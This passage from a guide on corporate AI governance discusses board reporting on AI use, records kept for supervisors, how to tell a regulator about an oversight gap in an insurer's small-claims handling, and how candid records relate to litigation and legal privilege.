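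A quarterly report suits most companies, with a rule that the signatory tells the board within a few days if a figure crosses a threshold. The tests behind the figures can run less often. The insurer might repeat the blind comparison once or twice a year and the shutdown once a year. Each figure therefore needs the date of its test, because a result from last spring could otherwise appear in four reports and look new each time.

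Supervisors collect information mostly through regular reporting and examinations, according to IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). They use surveys less often, though IOSCO says these can cover AI inventories, dependence on suppliers and spending on AI. A company should therefore keep the records behind its board report ready for supervisors and count its AI uses the same way each year. If it changes the definition of an AI use, it should report that year's total under both the old and new definitions, so that the change doesn't look like growth in AI use.

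Keeping a copy of every answer the company gives to a regulator, auditor, investor or liability insurer also helps it spot contradictions. The claims manager who wrote on an insurance form that AI makes no decisions about customers would have contradicted the first line of the board report.

### Telling a regulator about a gap

A supervisor will rarely be surprised to hear of a gap. One of Reuters' sources said that significant gaps remained at some euro zone banks that supervisors had asked to map their AI use and make sure they could switch it off. A supervisor may react much more severely if the company knew about a gap and hid it. British financial firms must tell their regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to be told.

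The insurer's most serious gap is the difference between its procedure and its handling of small claims. Before it writes to the regulator, it should find out roughly how long this has gone on and protect customers in the meantime, which should take days and not months. The core of the letter could be short:

> Our procedure requires a handler to approve every claim payment. Since at least January, handlers have approved about 7,000 small claims a month from a list, without opening the files. We do not yet know whether any customers received too little. From Monday, a handler will reassess ten of these claims a day. By 30 June we will have reassessed a random sample of 400 past claims, and we will send you the results and our plan to repay anyone we underpaid.

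The regulator learns the rule, the practice, the number of customers, what is still uncertain and when to expect more. If a company wrote instead that it was "enhancing its oversight framework", the regulator would probably ask for all the missing facts.

A company doesn't need to write to the regulator about every gap. If the insurer finds that a department has been using an unrecorded tool to correct spelling, it can add the tool to the inventory and mention the omission if someone asks. The case for telling the regulator promptly is strongest when customers may be losing money, when the company has already given the regulator a wrong answer, or when a critical operation has no working fallback. The company should promise only dates that it can meet, because missing one would mean it had reported a gap voluntarily and then failed to fix it on time.

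### When a candid record becomes evidence

Company lawyers may worry, with good reason, about a board report stating that AI settles 7,000 claims a month without meaningful review. If customers later sue over low payments, their lawyers could use that sentence to show that the directors knew. Shareholders can also obtain board papers in some disputes, and a vague report would give both groups less to quote.

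A vague report wouldn't hide much, because the log shows which files the handlers opened and a court can usually order the company to produce it. Leaving the sentence out would remove evidence that the directors knew about the problem, but also evidence that they were doing their job. Evidence of that second kind helped Boeing's directors when a Delaware court dismissed the door-plug lawsuit in August 2026. The omission would also make the problem less likely to be fixed, which would give customers more to sue about.

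A record becomes dangerous when nobody acts on it. Suppose the board report shows "not measured" beside the time to stop payments for six quarters, and then a fault sends out thousands of wrong payments while staff look for someone with the authority to stop them. The directors would have been better off with no report. Each missed threshold needs an owner and a date, and the next report has to record the outcome. If the directors decide to accept a risk, the minutes should give their reasons. A court is more likely to respect a considered decision, such as leaving small claims to the AI with random checks, than an unexplained silence.

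Legal privilege keeps confidential legal advice out of an opponent's hands, but the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that it protects only communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts. The insurer could ask its lawyers whether the unreviewed payments broke the law and keep their answer private, but sending them the spreadsheet first would not make the 7,000 payments secret. US federal law also lets banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against others.

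The practical solution is to keep facts and legal advice in separate documents. The board report and the letter to the regulator contain facts, figures, actions and dates. The lawyers' memo discusses whether any of this was unlawful and what it might cost. The company labels the memo as legal advice and sends it only to those who need it. The claims manager should not guess at either question in the report, because a careless phrase such as "we have probably been cheating customers" could hurt the company even if the sample of 400 claims later shows that no customer lost money.
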